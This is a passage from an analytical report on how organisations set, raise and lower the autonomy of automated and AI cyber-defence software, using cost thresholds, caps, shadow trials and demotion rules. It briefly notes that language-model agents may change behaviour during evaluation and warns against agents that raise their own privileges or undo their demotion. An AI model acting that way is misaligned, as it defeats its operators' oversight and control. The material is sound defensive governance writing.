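where *h* is the loss per hour across everything that the action stops, *t* is the number of hours until service returns, and *K* is whatever nobody can restore. Reach and importance determine *h*, and reversibility determines *t* and *K*. The payment server's $200,000 might be two hours at $100,000 an hour. If the company could reliably notice the mistake and restart the server within 15 minutes, *F* would fall to $25,000 and the threshold from 80% to 33%. Making an action easier to reverse can therefore justify more autonomy without any improvement in detection. The time must include noticing the mistake, which took Cloudflare half an hour in the phishing case.

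Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the technology firm Dariel, recommends a similar approach in IT-Online. He would let software gather evidence or isolate one computer with little or no approval, and give it less authority over actions that are harder to reverse, affect more of the network or change who has access to what. He suggests that managers name the processes in which an agent may act immediately, accepting that perhaps 1% or 2% of its actions will be false positives that someone has to reverse. That percentage is his illustration, not a measurement. A single error rate would also suit few actions. This one is needlessly strict for laptops, where the threshold is about 4%, and does not account for errors that affect 50 laptops at once.

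The invented company with the file server might adopt this policy:

| Action | Evidence required | Who decides | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy logs or memory | Any alert | Software | None |
| Block an outside address for 24 hours | A trusted threat report, and no contact with the address in 90 days of logs | Software | 200 an hour |
| Isolate an office computer | Estimate of at least 50% | Software, with review afterwards | 10 an hour |
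| Restrict an account to its usual computers | Estimate of at least 50% | Software, with review afterwards | 10 an hour |
| Disable an employee's account | Estimate of at least 80% | Software, with review afterwards | 5 an hour |
| Disable a program's account | Estimate of at least 90% | Software if only one program uses the account, otherwise a person | 1 an hour |
| Shut down a server | Any | A person | None |
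| Delete accounts, files or backups | Any | A person, using a separate tool | None |

The company requires a 50% probability of an attack before the software isolates a computer, although the simple threshold for a laptop is about 4%. The higher threshold keeps the number of mistaken isolations tolerable and allows for errors in the probability estimates. It also reduces protection, because the software will wait during some real attacks.

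An exclusion list overrides the table. This company's list contains the order-processing server, two emergency administrator accounts and the tools that staff use to reverse response actions. The tools are included because a response that disables them can prolong the damage it causes, as Cloudflare's engineers found. A short list is safer than a long one because each entry adds a risk. For example, if an attacker steals one of the emergency accounts, the software will not disable it, so the company needs somebody on call for alerts about those accounts.

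When the software reaches a cap, it stops and calls a person, who can approve the remaining actions as a batch. With a cap of ten isolations an hour, a faulty rule wrongly isolates ten laptops, at a cost of about $2,000, before anyone looks. During a real outbreak on 50 laptops, the same cap leaves 40 of them waiting for approval. Attackers who know about the cap can also use it up with decoys. By the eleventh alarm in an hour, though, someone needs to determine whether there is an outbreak or a broken rule, and an estimate for any one laptop can't show which.

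Software must also be unable to exceed these limits. A language-model agent will probably obey a written instruction not to disable administrators' accounts, but Slankamenac argues that the agent should not have permission to do anything important unless the system enforces an approval step. If the agent must never delete infrastructure, its login should not allow deletion.

### The file server under this policy

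At 02:14 the company's software estimates a 95% probability that an attacker is using the backup account from the sales computer. If each encrypted file costs $1 to restore, then at 2,000 files a minute, a fifteen-minute wait for approval costs $30,000.

| Action | Cost if there is no attack | Threshold during encryption | Threshold after encryption stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the sales computer | $500 | 1.6% | Already done |
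| Disable the backup account | $8,000 | 21% | 73% |
| Shut down the file server | $60,000 | 67% | 95.2% |

The threshold rule alone would let the software take all three actions at once, but it should begin with the cheapest one that is likely to work. Isolating the sales computer stops the encryption by cutting the connection the attacker is using to encrypt files. The attacker still has the password and might log in from somewhere else, so the last column assumes that waiting now costs $3,000. At 95%, shutting down the server is no longer justified. *D* changes after every action, so the software has to estimate it again on each pass through the loop.

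The rule would still allow the software to disable the account, but the policy does not, because order processing uses the same account. The threshold compares disabling the account now with disabling it later, so it leaves out the orders that the company would lose even if the diagnosis were right. Those losses matter when a less disruptive action is available. Here, the software can restrict the account to the two computers that normally use it, which keeps out the attacker and lets orders continue.

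So the software isolates the sales computer, restricts the account and calls the analyst on duty, who decides about the password and the server. Orders continue whether or not this was an attack, but if an administrator had moved the backup job to a spare computer, the company loses one night's backup.

### The NCSC's framework

In September 2026 the NCSC proposed its own way of rating defensive actions. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, opens the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* with the security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems political. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises the argument that an attacker's software gets a clear signal when an exploit works, whereas defensive work often has no clear sign of success. Defenders also act on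 the live systems they are trying to protect, where a patch may take down remote access or a firewall rule may break a business function. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each action and be accountable for it.

According to Martin, the framework rates the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns* quotes Donald McFarlane, a board member of the security company Xcape, who lists the criteria as potency, scope, criticality, rollout confidence and recoverability. His term "rollout confidence" suggests that predictability means how sure the organisation is that the action will have only the expected effect.

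In the file server case, the framework distinguishes between two actions that work equally well against the attacker. Restricting the backup account affects one account, leaves orders running and is easy to undo. Shutting down the server is also reversible, but it is far too risky to automate because it affects everyone, stops an important system and may have unexpected side effects.

These criteria all cover the harm done by acting, or uncertainty about that harm, but not the damage done by waiting. This is reasonable in a framework for finding the safest actions to automate, because an action with a tiny *F* has a low threshold in almost any serious attack. The criteria help less when acting and waiting could both do serious harm. A company losing $1 million a minute might sensibly let software shut down a payment server, even if that action scores badly on all five criteria, but it would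 also need an estimate of *D* to see this.

Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat reports for analysts. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* explains that the lowest-risk tasks often involve advising a person rather than affecting a system directly. The advice can be wrong, but a person can reject it before anything changes.

He also wants proof that a "low risk" action really is low risk, and regards getting it as a research problem. ITPro reports two examples: AI might analyse traffic logs to prove that an organisation knows every route by which clients connect, or take a program apart to establish every network call it could make. With such proof, a defender could close unused routes or block unnecessary calls without fear of breaking something.

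Ninety days of logs record only the routes clients used in that period, and could miss an auditor who connects once a year. Analyzing the program itself avoids this gap because it covers calls the program has not yet made. No method can produce an exact list of routes for every possible program, but a list that includes every real route and some extra ones would be enough to make it safe to block all other routes. The analysis also has to cover settings the program reads from elsewhere, because they can change where it connects.

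Chismon's demand that a human weigh each action seems to conflict with automating any of them. One answer is for people to approve classes of action in advance, as Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, also quoted by Global Security Mag, proposes. These would be low-risk, reversible actions, each with a clear owner for the asset, fixed checks and a tested rollback. Changes with broad or uncertain effects would still need approval at the time. A named person would then answer for the policy, although nobody would weigh each pre-approved action before it runs.

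In 2026 the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI agents in general. The Australian agency, ASD's ACSC, notes that other solutions for repetitive tasks may carry less risk than an agent. Information Security Buzz reports that the guidance recommends low-risk uses, strong human oversight, and putting resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. The guidance also describes agents' behaviour as potentially unpredictable. That unpredictability affects how an action is rated, because isolating a laptop is less predictable when an agent writes the command itself than when a fixed command does it.

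The NCSC says agentic defence is not ready to rely on, even though it is building Cyber Shield, a national system that will use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses. In October 2026 it introduced an AI chapter in its research problem book. Its 24 November advice on automated attack tools, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, was still to put basic security first because agentic defence will take time to mature.

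### Low-regret actions

An older method, from the Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense (IACD) project, avoids much of the difficulty of estimating *p* by choosing actions that do little harm when they are wrong. Johns Hopkins APL's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) describes actions that defend a device or network without breaking anything. Some qualify because they are unlikely to disrupt the business. Others deal with a confirmed threat in the way experts recommend, as antivirus software does, and most people already let these run on their own computers every day.

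IACD sorts actions by their benefit and the regret they would cause. The worst combination is a drastic action against a risk that nobody has confirmed or whose severity is unknown. IACD advises moving these cases into another category through investigation and better basic security. It also observes that most organisations avoid automated response because they doubt they have the information to judge an action's impact reliably.

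For actions with high benefit and high regret, IACD suggests looking at changes that the organisation already permits. If the company restarts a server every Sunday under an approved procedure, it can work out when an attack calls for the same restart. It can also rehearse the response regularly when there is no attack, to learn whether the action is low-regret. For example, the invented company could change the backup account's password every month. The first change would probably break order processing, but during working hours, with staff ready to repair it. After several successful changes, the company would have good evidence that it can replace the password during an attack. That evidence covers only the conditions of the rehearsals, and a rehearsal on a quiet Sunday may not show what the same change would do during the month-end accounts.

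In *Applying Low Regret Methodology for Response to Indicators White Paper*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) applies the method to indicators of compromise, which are signs of known attacks, such as the address of a criminal's server. Analysing these indicators takes so much work that many security teams don't try to use them, so CISA describes software that checks them against the organisation's logs, reputation services and policy, blocks the ones that qualify and passes the rest to a person. An address that nobody at the organisation has ever contacted would be a good candidate for blocking, but one that a large hosting provider shares among thousands of websites would not.

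In pilot work, the Johns Hopkins laboratory found that up to 99% of incoming indicators "that are not false positives" could meet the low-regret threshold, according to CISA. This is the developer's own figure, and "up to" makes it a best result. It also excludes false positives, so it doesn't show how many of a company's automatic blocks would be mistakes. CISA has since archived the paper's summary and warns that the archive may be out of date.

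Under the rule, a low-regret action has such a small *F* that even weak evidence justifies it. If a wrong block costs $10 and waiting costs $1,000, blocking is justified once *p* exceeds about 1%. The method doesn't need a precise estimate of *p*, but it depends heavily on getting *F* right, and the small costs of wrong blocks can add up when software blocks thousands of addresses.

### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

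Microsoft's product takes actions that can do real harm when they are wrong, including suspending accounts and cutting off devices. Letting it act without approval therefore has to be justified more by strong evidence of an attack than by a claim that mistakes do little harm. Microsoft says that in the version for smaller businesses, the software begins to contain the affected device and the accounts on it as soon as it detects a human-operated attack. People supervise these actions but don't have to approve them first, an arrangement known as "human on the loop".

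Microsoft's "attack disruption" feature is on by default, according to the security blogger Jeffrey Appel, but what it can do depends on what the customer has installed. Containing a device automatically requires Defender for Endpoint, with device discovery set to "standard". Suspending an account uses a separate product, Defender for Identity. Actions on outside platforms, such as the identity service Okta or Amazon's cloud, were still in preview in 2026 and require a connection to Microsoft's log-analysis platform.

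The range of actions has grown. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* describes blocking addresses linked to devices that the customer doesn't manage, and a form of containment meant to protect important systems while keeping them working. The containment is an attempt to reduce *F*. In May 2026 Microsoft was testing automatic isolation of devices. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a warning from the SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation, that in certain conditions an attacker could use the new function to disable every user account. A cap on actions per hour would limit this kind of network-wide error provoked by an attacker.

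Microsoft, which sells the software, says its investigations keep the signal-to-noise ratio high, meaning that real attacks should greatly outnumber false alarms among the cases the software acts on. To estimate *p* from this claim, a customer would need to know what share of containments were wrong, preferably in networks like its own. A good overall ratio could hide poor performance on, say, unusual backup jobs.

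Microsoft advises against exempting accounts because exemptions can weaken protection against sophisticated attacks. The advice is sound for *D*, because attackers have more reason to steal an exempt account. But a mistaken automated action harms the customer, who usually knows more than Microsoft about what an account does. It seems sensible for the invented company to exclude its backup account until it gives its two programs separate accounts.

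An exclusion may cover less than an administrator expects. According to Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions*, the exemption applies to attack disruption but not to responses triggered by custom detections, which customers write themselves. If a company exempted its backup account and later wrote a rule to disable any account that overwrites files too quickly, the rule would still disable the backup account.

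Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that the incident page labels suspended users and contained devices, and that staff can release one by selecting it. A single mistake is therefore easy to reverse if someone is available to notice it, but releasing several hundred accounts one at a time would take much longer.

### Dependencies that nobody recorded

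All of these methods depend on someone being able to predict what an action will disrupt. If nobody has recorded that order processing uses the backup account, the software will rate disabling that account as low-risk every time. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* warns that AI-driven defence without a clear view of the network risks becoming "automated guesswork". Rik Ferguson of Forescout, which sells tools for seeing what is on a network, says in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that AI cannot make up for poor knowledge of the assets, and that a mistaken response at a hospital, a government body or an industrial plant may cause as much disruption as the attacker would have.

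The objection is right about the ratings, but that doesn't mean the software should always need human approval. A reviewer who looks at the same incomplete record at 02:16 will probably approve the same mistake. Human approval helps when the reviewer happens to know about the dependency or has time to find out.

A company can also include the risk of unexpected disruption in its estimate of *F*. Suppose that one office laptop in fifty runs something important that nobody has recorded, such as a payroll job, and that cutting it off costs $50,000. The average cost of a wrong isolation rises from $200 to about $1,200, and the threshold rises from 4% to 19%, so the company's policy of acting at 50% still makes sense. Past isolations provide only a rough check on the one-in-fifty assumption. If 100 isolations have caused no unexpected disruption, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%,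 which would put the threshold at about 25%.

Servers are harder, because a company shuts them down too rarely to collect such figures and the surprises may be much larger. It is safer to treat a server or a program's account as important until someone has shown otherwise, through rehearsals or the kind of proof Chismon wants. A company with poor records can automate very little on that basis, but it can still let the software isolate laptops a few at a time.

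## How are autonomy levels set, raised and lowered?

A company that lets its software isolate laptops without approval, but requires approval to shut down servers, has set two autonomy levels. Comparing the harm from a mistake with the harm from waiting helps the company choose each level. It also needs names for the levels between asking first and acting alone, and a procedure for changing a level when the evidence changes.

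### Scales of automation

The usual starting point for setting autonomy levels is a ten-level scale from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale describes how a person and a computer can share a decision. At level 1 the person makes every decision. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it doesn't need approval, but it tells the person in time to stop the action. At level 10 the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

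A single number is too crude to describe the automation of a job with several parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore separated four functions that can each be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. At the invented company with the file server, software collects the logs, estimates a 95% probability of an attack and sends the command that disables an account. These three functions are highly automated, but an analyst decides whether to disable the backup account.

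*BlueSTAR* (2026), which proposes a system of AI agents for cyber defence, reports that many security teams have already automated detection and scripted responses, while analysts still judge which alerts are real and which remedy is best. It argues that this division was sound only while attacks moved at human speed. As evidence that attacks have changed, it cites an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which AI did 80–90% of the work against about thirty targets and people intervened at only four to six points.

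Ali and Fransen call a component autonomous only if it has four capabilities: awareness, decision making, actuation and adaptation. The first three roughly cover the functions above. Adaptation means that the system learns from outcomes and changes its behaviour. This complicates any decision to trust software on its record, because it may have learned to behave differently since.

### A five-step ladder

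Five steps are enough to describe most response actions. The ladder below is an illustration adapted from the 1978 scale, not an industry standard.

| Step | What the software does | If nobody answers | 1978 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recommend | Proposes an action for a person to carry out | Nothing happens | 3–4 |
| 2. Prepare and wait | Prepares the commands and runs them once a person approves | Nothing happens | 5 |
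| 3. Act unless stopped | Announces the action and runs it after a set time | The action runs late | 6 |
| 4. Act and report | Runs the action at once and asks a person to review it | The action has already run | 7 |
| 5. Act within a policy | Runs and logs the action, and people review the policy and logs periodically | The action has already run, and a mistake may last until the next review | 8 |

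The ladder omits the lowest levels, at which the computer offers no advice or only a list of options. It also omits the highest two, at which the computer chooses what to tell people, because an organisation needs a complete log to investigate an automated action that goes wrong.

The most important difference on the ladder is between "prepare and wait" and "act unless stopped", because if nobody responds, the software holds back at the first level and acts at the second. At 02:14 the attacker is encrypting 2,000 files a minute and the analyst is asleep. If the software waits for approval, the encryption continues until the analyst wakes up. If it acts after a two-minute veto period, the company loses another 4,000 files, or $4,000 at a dollar each, while nobody is awake to object. A veto period makes more sense during office hours, when someone is watching and the administrator who moved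 the backup job can object.

### One level for each action and class of asset

The earlier policy for the file-server company gives these four actions the following places on the ladder:

| Action | Class of asset | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy memory | Any computer | Act within a policy | It interrupts almost nothing |
| Isolate | Office computers | Act and report | It stops one person's work, and staff can reconnect the machine |
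| Disable | Accounts shared by several programs | Prepare and wait | It stops order processing as well as backups |
| Shut down | File servers | Prepare and wait | It stops everyone's access to files |

The autonomy levels in this table depend on both the action and the machine. A single "act and report" setting for the whole product would let the software shut down the file server on its own, while making it wait for approval everywhere would give an attacker an extra fifteen minutes on every laptop. The level can't be set by action alone either, because isolating the order-processing server would do far more harm than isolating the sales computer.

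Levels can also change because the assets change. Once the company gives its backup and order programs separate accounts, disabling the backup account no longer stops orders. The company could then reasonably move that action up to "act unless stopped" during office hours, even though the response software has not improved.

Deciding how finely to divide the assets is harder. Eight types of action on ten classes of asset make 80 combinations, most of which would come up too rarely to provide much evidence. Evidence builds up quickly for a broad class such as "all laptops", but that class may include the one laptop that runs payroll. The company should divide a class only when it knows that a mistake would do much more harm on some of its assets than on others.

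### Published schemes

Other scales use similar numbers for different things. Ko describes four phases of maturity for the technology as a whole, starting with tools that combine data from many sources, then workflows that people program in advance. In 2020 he placed most security products in the first phase. A product's phase indicates what it can do, but a capable product may still need approval for every action.

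*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, from manual to fully autonomous. It links each level to a human role and to the trust a task requires, so monitoring and incident response can have different levels in the same centre. Its case study of a language-model assistant in a simulated operations centre reports lower workloads for analysts. This is some evidence that such an assistant helps people, but weaker evidence about how well software can contain attacks on its own.

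The scheme in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) is closer to the ladder. It comes from network operations, where incidents are mostly faults rather than attacks. At level 0 the agent advises, at level 1 it acts with prior approval, at level 2 it acts with later review, and at level 3 it acts without human involvement in approved categories. No level has a veto period. At level 4 the agent can refine its own procedures based on results. This is separate from whether it needs approval to act, since an agent could rewrite its playbook and still need permission for each action.

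A claim that a product has reached "level 3" means little unless the maker names the scale. On the 1978 scale, a level 3 system makes a suggestion that a person may ignore.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) compares attacking and defending systems built on language models. The attacking systems cluster at level 3 of its scale and mostly run without human approval. The defending systems are spread across levels 0 to 2, with only a few at level 3. The survey usefully separates whether an agent needs approval from whether it can execute actions, since an agent that can only write reports may need no approval and still be unable to change anything. The survey is a year old and covers published systems, so it can't establish how many companies now let their defences act alone.

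*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) puts less emphasis on a numbered level than on the conditions in which software may act. It borrows the idea of an operational design domain from the regulation of self-driving vehicles, which may let a vehicle drive itself only on certain roads and in certain weather. A similar rule for cyber defence might let software isolate office computers only while log collection is complete and the tool for reconnecting them is working. If either condition fails, the software loses that authority even though nobody has changed its level.

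### Settings in commercial products

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint has five automation levels for the threats that its automatic investigations find, and an administrator sets one for each group of devices. At "full", the product deals with malicious files without approval. Of the three "semi" levels, one requires approval for files in any folder, one only for files in core system folders, and one for files anywhere outside temporary folders. The lowest level has no automated response. Microsoft therefore uses the device group and the folder as rough guides to how much harm a mistake would do. The folder is a workable guide for deleting a suspicious download, but it does not show which programs share an account.

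Darktrace, a British security company, offers a human confirmation mode, in which its response product waits for approval, and an autonomous mode, in which it acts without approval. A customer can schedule the modes, for example by requiring confirmation during office hours and letting the product act on its own at night. Waiting for approval does more harm when nobody is at work to give it. But staff are slower to notice a mistaken action at night, so the customer should check that the actions are easy to reverse before relying on the schedule.

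D3 Security's *What Is Graduated Autonomy?* describes four modes for its product Morpheus AI, which a customer sets separately for each class of work. The product also tags each command with its risk, which determines whether the command needs approval. The company argues that limits based on an action's risk last better than settings that somebody has to maintain, because those settings go out of date unnoticed. This is a fair criticism of long lists of exceptions, but a command's risk depends on its target, so the tags still rely on somebody keeping the record of dependencies up to date.

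### Running in shadow mode

The company can run the software in shadow mode before letting it act. The software receives live data and records what it would have done, but changes nothing. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for AI agents in general, has a similar observe-only stage for each skill. After a set number of sessions, a person can authorise the agent to start work at the lowest tier. Every later promotion requires evidence of competence in that skill and a recorded human authorisation.

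At the file-server company, the software would store the time, the evidence, its probability estimate and the exact command it would have sent. Analysts shouldn't see this record until they have made their own decisions, because seeing the software's recommendation would influence the decisions the company wants to compare it with.

Suppose that over six months the software would have isolated an office computer in 400 cases, and analysts isolated the same computer in 380 of them. The company investigates the other 20 and finds that the analysts missed an attack in 12 and the software was wrong in 8. Counting every disagreement as a software error would give an error rate of 5%, but the confirmed errors amount to 2%. The company should also investigate a random sample of the 380 agreements, since the software and the analysts may have made the same mistake. It should also count the attacks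 that the software missed.

If the sample reveals no serious problem, a 2% rate is low enough for isolating laptops, because the company already accepts a much higher rate by letting the software act at a probability of 50%.

Shadow mode can't test the software on alerts that analysts ignore, though, because there is no human decision to compare with. Mohsin and colleagues cite a global study in which security teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them. Once the software can act, it may act on those alerts too. The company can partly fix this by investigating a random sample of them.

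Later decisions in the same incident are also hard to compare, so the software's first decision gives the cleanest comparison. If the software would have isolated the sales computer at 02:14 but the analyst did it at 02:31, the software spends those 17 minutes responding to an attack that its own action might have ended.

A larger limitation is that shadow mode never shows what an action breaks. The software could match the analysts' diagnosis and correctly recommend disabling the backup account in ten real attacks, but those results would not show what disabling it does to the orders. A test in a replica may find some of these effects. After the shadow stage, the company should also use "prepare and wait" for a time, where commands run for real but only after a person approves each one.

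The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from five countries, warns that language-model agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. The trial should therefore resemble normal operation as closely as possible. The guidance also notes that the same prompt can lead to different actions, so one good decision in a given situation doesn't guarantee the same decision next time.

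### How long a clean record has to be

A record without errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If each action has a probability *q* of being a misfire, and the actions are independent, the probability of *n* clean actions in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *q* is the value at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so

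*q* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Independent actions with no errors | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To show an error rate below 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 actions without an error. At the shadow trial's rate of 800 isolations a year, this would take nearly four years. A single error raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of actions, so the company would then need about 4,700 actions in total.

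The target depends on how many actions the software takes and how much harm each mistake does. In an example from D3 Security, a system that is 99% accurate and handles 10,000 alerts a day makes 100 mistakes a day. Getting below one mistake a day would require an error rate under 0.01%, and showing that the system meets it would take about 30,000 decisions without a mistake. The system makes that many decisions in three days, but checking whether they were right takes longer.

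These figures are optimistic if the actions aren't independent. When one detection rule sets off 50 isolations during a single outbreak, the company learns much less than it would from 50 separate incidents, so it is safer to count the outbreak as one trial. A company that counts machines instead could record 3,000 "clean actions" from 60 outbreaks, but 60 trials only put the bound at about 5%.

An update can also make the record irrelevant, as with the Defender rule that began deleting shortcuts. The company should store the model, detection rule and tool versions with each result. After a large change, it should rerun old cases and return to shadow mode for a while rather than rely on the whole record.

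The *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* scheme promotes an agent only after sustained performance on four measures: the share of incidents it resolves correctly without help, the average time to a verified resolution, how often its actions are rolled back and how often people override it. Using several measures makes the scheme less likely to promote an agent that is fast but has poor judgement. A low rollback or override rate is good evidence only if someone independently investigates a sample of the actions, because damage may go unnoticed and reviewers may approve everything.

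### Actions that can't earn a record

If the company shuts down its file server in response to attacks twice a year, collecting 3,000 cases would take 1,500 years. Even 30 cases would take 15 years and leave an upper bound of 9.5%. A vendor can combine records from thousands of customers to help test whether its software recognises attacks. These records are much less helpful for assessing the consequences of a shutdown, because different programs depend on other companies' file servers.

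Even a long track record covers only the cases that came up. Suppose the software misjudges one situation in 10,000, when a log contains a particular misleading entry. It will probably handle 3,000 ordinary cases without a mistake, but an attacker who discovers the entry can insert it every time, and the error rate in those attacks may be close to 100%. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) states more generally that autonomous incident response has no formal safety guarantees when conditions change or an adversary manipulates the system. A good track record is a stronger reason to raise autonomy for network faults, because faults such as broken cables don't adapt to exploit the software's weaknesses.

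For this reason, some proposals rely on properties of the action as well as past accuracy. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) supports higher autonomy when several conditions hold:

- someone can reverse the action;
- an independent check on the result exists, and its quality has been measured;
- the time available is too short for a competent review;
- the volume would turn review into a formality; and
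- delay benefits the attacker.

It considers sorting alerts and releasing patches to a few machines first as suitable today. Isolating an office computer also meets most of the conditions. Shutting down the file server may be urgent, but the company has no measured, independent way to check whether each shutdown was right.

Kang and colleagues would authorise autonomous defence only when people can limit it, interrupt it, recover from it and reconstruct what happened. They therefore require tamper-evident logs, human involvement, rollback playbooks and controlled moves to a safe state. An auditor can check these before the software acts, which makes the approach attractive for rare cases. The protection also doesn't depend on having seen the attack before, because a wrongly disconnected laptop works again once reconnected, whatever caused the mistake. Kang and colleagues illustrate their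 audit with two ways autonomous defence could fail, so there is little evidence yet about whether systems that pass it cause fewer outages.

For the file server, the company could instead automate a smaller action that it can test repeatedly, such as refusing file changes from one computer or making one folder read-only. Some actions should stay at "prepare and wait" permanently, and the company shouldn't treat that as a failure of the software.

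### Demotion

Lowering an autonomy level should take much less evidence than raising it, and software can do it without human approval. In *The Digital Apprentice*, the system automatically moves a skill down a tier when its quality falls. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, patterns of human overrides trigger an automatic review and may lead to demotion.

This asymmetry makes statistical sense because it takes far fewer actions to detect a large rise in errors than to confirm that errors are very rare. The company needed 3,000 clean actions to show that the error rate was below 0.1%. Suppose it returns laptop isolation to "prepare and wait" after three misfires in any block of 50 actions. If a faulty update has raised the true error rate to 20%, a block triggers the rule more than 99% of the time. If the rate is an acceptable 2%, each block has about an 8% chance of causing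 a needless demotion.

The file-server company might use these triggers:

| Trigger | Automatic change |
|---|---|
| Three misfires in 50 isolations | Laptop isolation returns to "prepare and wait" |
| One misfire that stops an important service | That action waits for approval on every asset until someone has investigated |
| A new model or a large change to the detection rules | Affected actions return to shadow mode |
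| Missing logs from a group of machines | Actions on that group wait for approval |
| Signs that an attacker controls the response software | The software loses its access to the network and its credentials |

Teams can count misfires from the automated actions that people reverse, but only if someone records the reason for each reversal. Some reversals follow a correct action, as when an analyst removes malware from an isolated laptop and then reconnects it.

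Attackers can also exploit automatic demotion. An attacker could provoke three false isolations in the afternoon, wait for the software to lose its authority to act alone, and start encrypting files at night. The company can limit this risk by demoting only the affected action and calling an analyst after every demotion. It should also check whether the false isolations had a common cause before restoring the level. Never demoting the software would be worse, because a faulty rule could keep isolating as many laptops as the cap allows every hour.

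The same reasoning supports the call in joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners for rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The guidance also recommends reducing trust in an agent after anomalies and preventing agents from changing their own privileges. A response agent that can demote itself is harmless in most cases, but if it can also undo a demotion, there is no effective limit on its permissions.

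### Starting small

The official joint guidance tells organisations to limit AI agents to low-risk tasks and to increase the agents' access and autonomy in phases. Organisations should evaluate agents continuously and use the results when deciding whether to widen an agent's scope or, after failures, reduce it. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. The guidance doesn't set a maximum error rate or a minimum number of trials, so each organisation has to choose its own standard of evidence.

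Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports on interim advice that the NCSC published on 20 August 2026. The NCSC recommends that organisations first assess whether a system needs autonomy, how much it needs and what could go wrong, all before deploying it. It also says they should be able to halt the system immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the AI model, and should regularly reassess whether its autonomy still matches the risk they are willing to take.

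Regular reassessment matters because software's authority can grow without anyone deciding to raise its autonomy level. The joint guidance gives a hypothetical example of a procurement agent that receives broad access at the start. Nobody reviews its permissions afterwards, and other agents come to rely on it. An attacker who compromises one minor tool can then approve payments. Response software could gain authority in a similar way if administrators keep adding it to new networks under the old settings.

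*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends recording every expansion of autonomy as a decision by a named person. The file-server company could add an expiry date to each record. If nobody had reviewed the evidence for laptop isolation after six months, the action would return to "prepare and wait". This would occasionally delay isolation by fifteen minutes during a real attack, so someone should receive a reminder well before the expiry date.

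## What can human oversight achieve when responses take seconds?

People can oversee response software by setting its policy before an attack, approving individual actions, stopping actions in progress, or reviewing them afterwards. Each task requires different information and a different amount of time, and each can prevent only some misfires.

| Task | What the person needs to know | Time available | Misfires it can prevent |
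|---|---|---|---|
| Set the policy | What depends on each system, and what a mistake would cost | Days or weeks | Actions that are too broad for a whole class of assets |
| Approve one action | The evidence, other explanations for it, and what the target supports | Minutes | A wrong diagnosis or target, if the person notices it |
| Stop actions under way | How many actions are running, and on which machines | Seconds or minutes | The later actions in a series |
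| Review afterwards | A full record of the decision and its effects | Hours or days | Repeats of the same mistake |

At the file-server company, someone setting the policy on a weekday afternoon can ask the order team which programs use the backup account, but an analyst who receives an approval request at 02:16 can't. However, the person setting the policy doesn't know that an administrator will move the backup job to a spare computer next month. An analyst who has heard about the move can refuse the request.

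Where no specialist is present, human control has to come mainly from rules set in advance. The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme, which ended in March 2025, developed a "cyber first aid" agent for machines such as drones. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* explains that the agent either triggers containment or recommends it to an operator who isn't a security expert. Its developers planned to add "rules of engagement" that influence which actions it selects. An operator without training may be unable to judge a recommendation, so the people who write those rules make most of the important decisions.

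### Approval against the clock

The usual measure of an intruder's speed is breakout time, the time from first access to a network until the intruder moves to a second machine. CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report* put the average for criminal intrusions in 2024 at 48 minutes and the fastest at 51 seconds. The 2026 edition put the 2025 average at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. These figures come from a vendor and cover the intrusions it observed, and many intrusions can be much faster than the average.

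Suppose approving a response takes 15 minutes. If an intruder needs 29 minutes to spread, the approval arrives in time as long as the software raises the alarm within the first 14 minutes, but it arrives far too late if the intruder needs only 27 seconds. A company can therefore require approval and still contain many intrusions before they spread, but if it requires approval for every response, it can't contain the fastest ones in time.

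CSET points out that large uploads and downloads take time, and that even automated attackers may go slowly to avoid detection. Defenders can also slow their own network so that people can keep up. If the file server limited each account to 50 file changes a minute, the attacker at the invented company would encrypt 750 files instead of 30,000 during a fifteen-minute wait. Legitimate bulk jobs would slow down too, but that does much less harm than disabling their accounts.

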